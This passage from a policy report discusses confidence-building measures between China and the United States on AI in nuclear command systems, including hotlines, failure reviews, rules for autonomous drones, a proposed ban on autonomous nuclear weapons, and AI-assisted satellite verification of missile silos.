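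A hotline helps only if the other side answers and believes the message. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined to take a call from his American counterpart. A government might also hesitate to admit that its warning system had failed. If governments agreed in peacetime on a short list of events to report, with a standard form for each, a report would seem more routine and less like an admission of failure or an attempt to deceive.

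National failure reviews require the least trust. The United States began a review of its nuclear safeguards in 2022, and SIPRI recommends that any such review examine failures of AI models and threats to information security. China could conduct its own review in secret. If its engineers found and removed a dangerous connection, everyone would be safer, even if China never announced the fix.

The two countries could also compare methods without exchanging results. For example, American engineers might explain how they test whether one faulty sensor can corrupt another. The precedent is discouraging, though, because China failed to get American help with technical locks in the 1990s.

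Countries can often see whether others are following rules on behaviour. In 2014, China and the United States joined a voluntary code for unplanned encounters between naval ships, and SIPRI proposes building on it to cover autonomous systems. A rule might require drones to keep a set distance from submarines. A submarine's crew could detect a drone that came too close without knowing anything about its software, but they might have to reveal the submarine's position to complain.

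SIPRI also proposes an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. It thinks the ban might have to cover vehicles and missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, so that governments could not avoid it by calling a system conventional. China would then have to decide whether a DF-26 with ship-recognition software counted as autonomous. A narrower ban on nuclear-armed drones would be easier to negotiate because no country is publicly known to have put one into service.

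None of these measures would prove that humans were in control, though a failure review or a working hotline could still prevent an accident. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), a commentary from an Indian think tank, argues that rivalry and uneven commitments limit what even the General Assembly's resolution can achieve.

### AI as a tool for inspectors

AI could help to check promises about missiles, warheads and nuclear factories, though it can do little to check promises about AI itself. The UN General Assembly wants governments to explore its use in verifying disarmament, and Chen and Zhu suggested using it to monitor nuclear facilities in a 2018 report for Tsinghua University. The United States already uses AI to search large amounts of data from different sources for signs of illicit nuclear activity.

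The benefit is clearest with satellite images. Photographing each of China's 320 desert silos daily would produce 116,800 images a year. If a program picked out the 1 per cent with the most change, analysts would need to examine only about three a day. They could then ask China to explain a new road or an open lid.

Mistakes would matter less here than in missile warning. If the program mistook a maintenance lorry for a missile transporter, inspectors would ask an unnecessary question, and they would have days or weeks to correct the error. But each side would want to know that the other had not rigged the software to report false violations or overlook real ones. The two sides could develop the software together, train it on images both had approved, and run separate copies on the same pictures.

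China would have a more serious objection, because a program that counts mobile launchers for an inspector can also find them for an attacker. One solution would be to give inspectors only images that were at least a week old. The count would still be useful, but the launchers would have had time to move.
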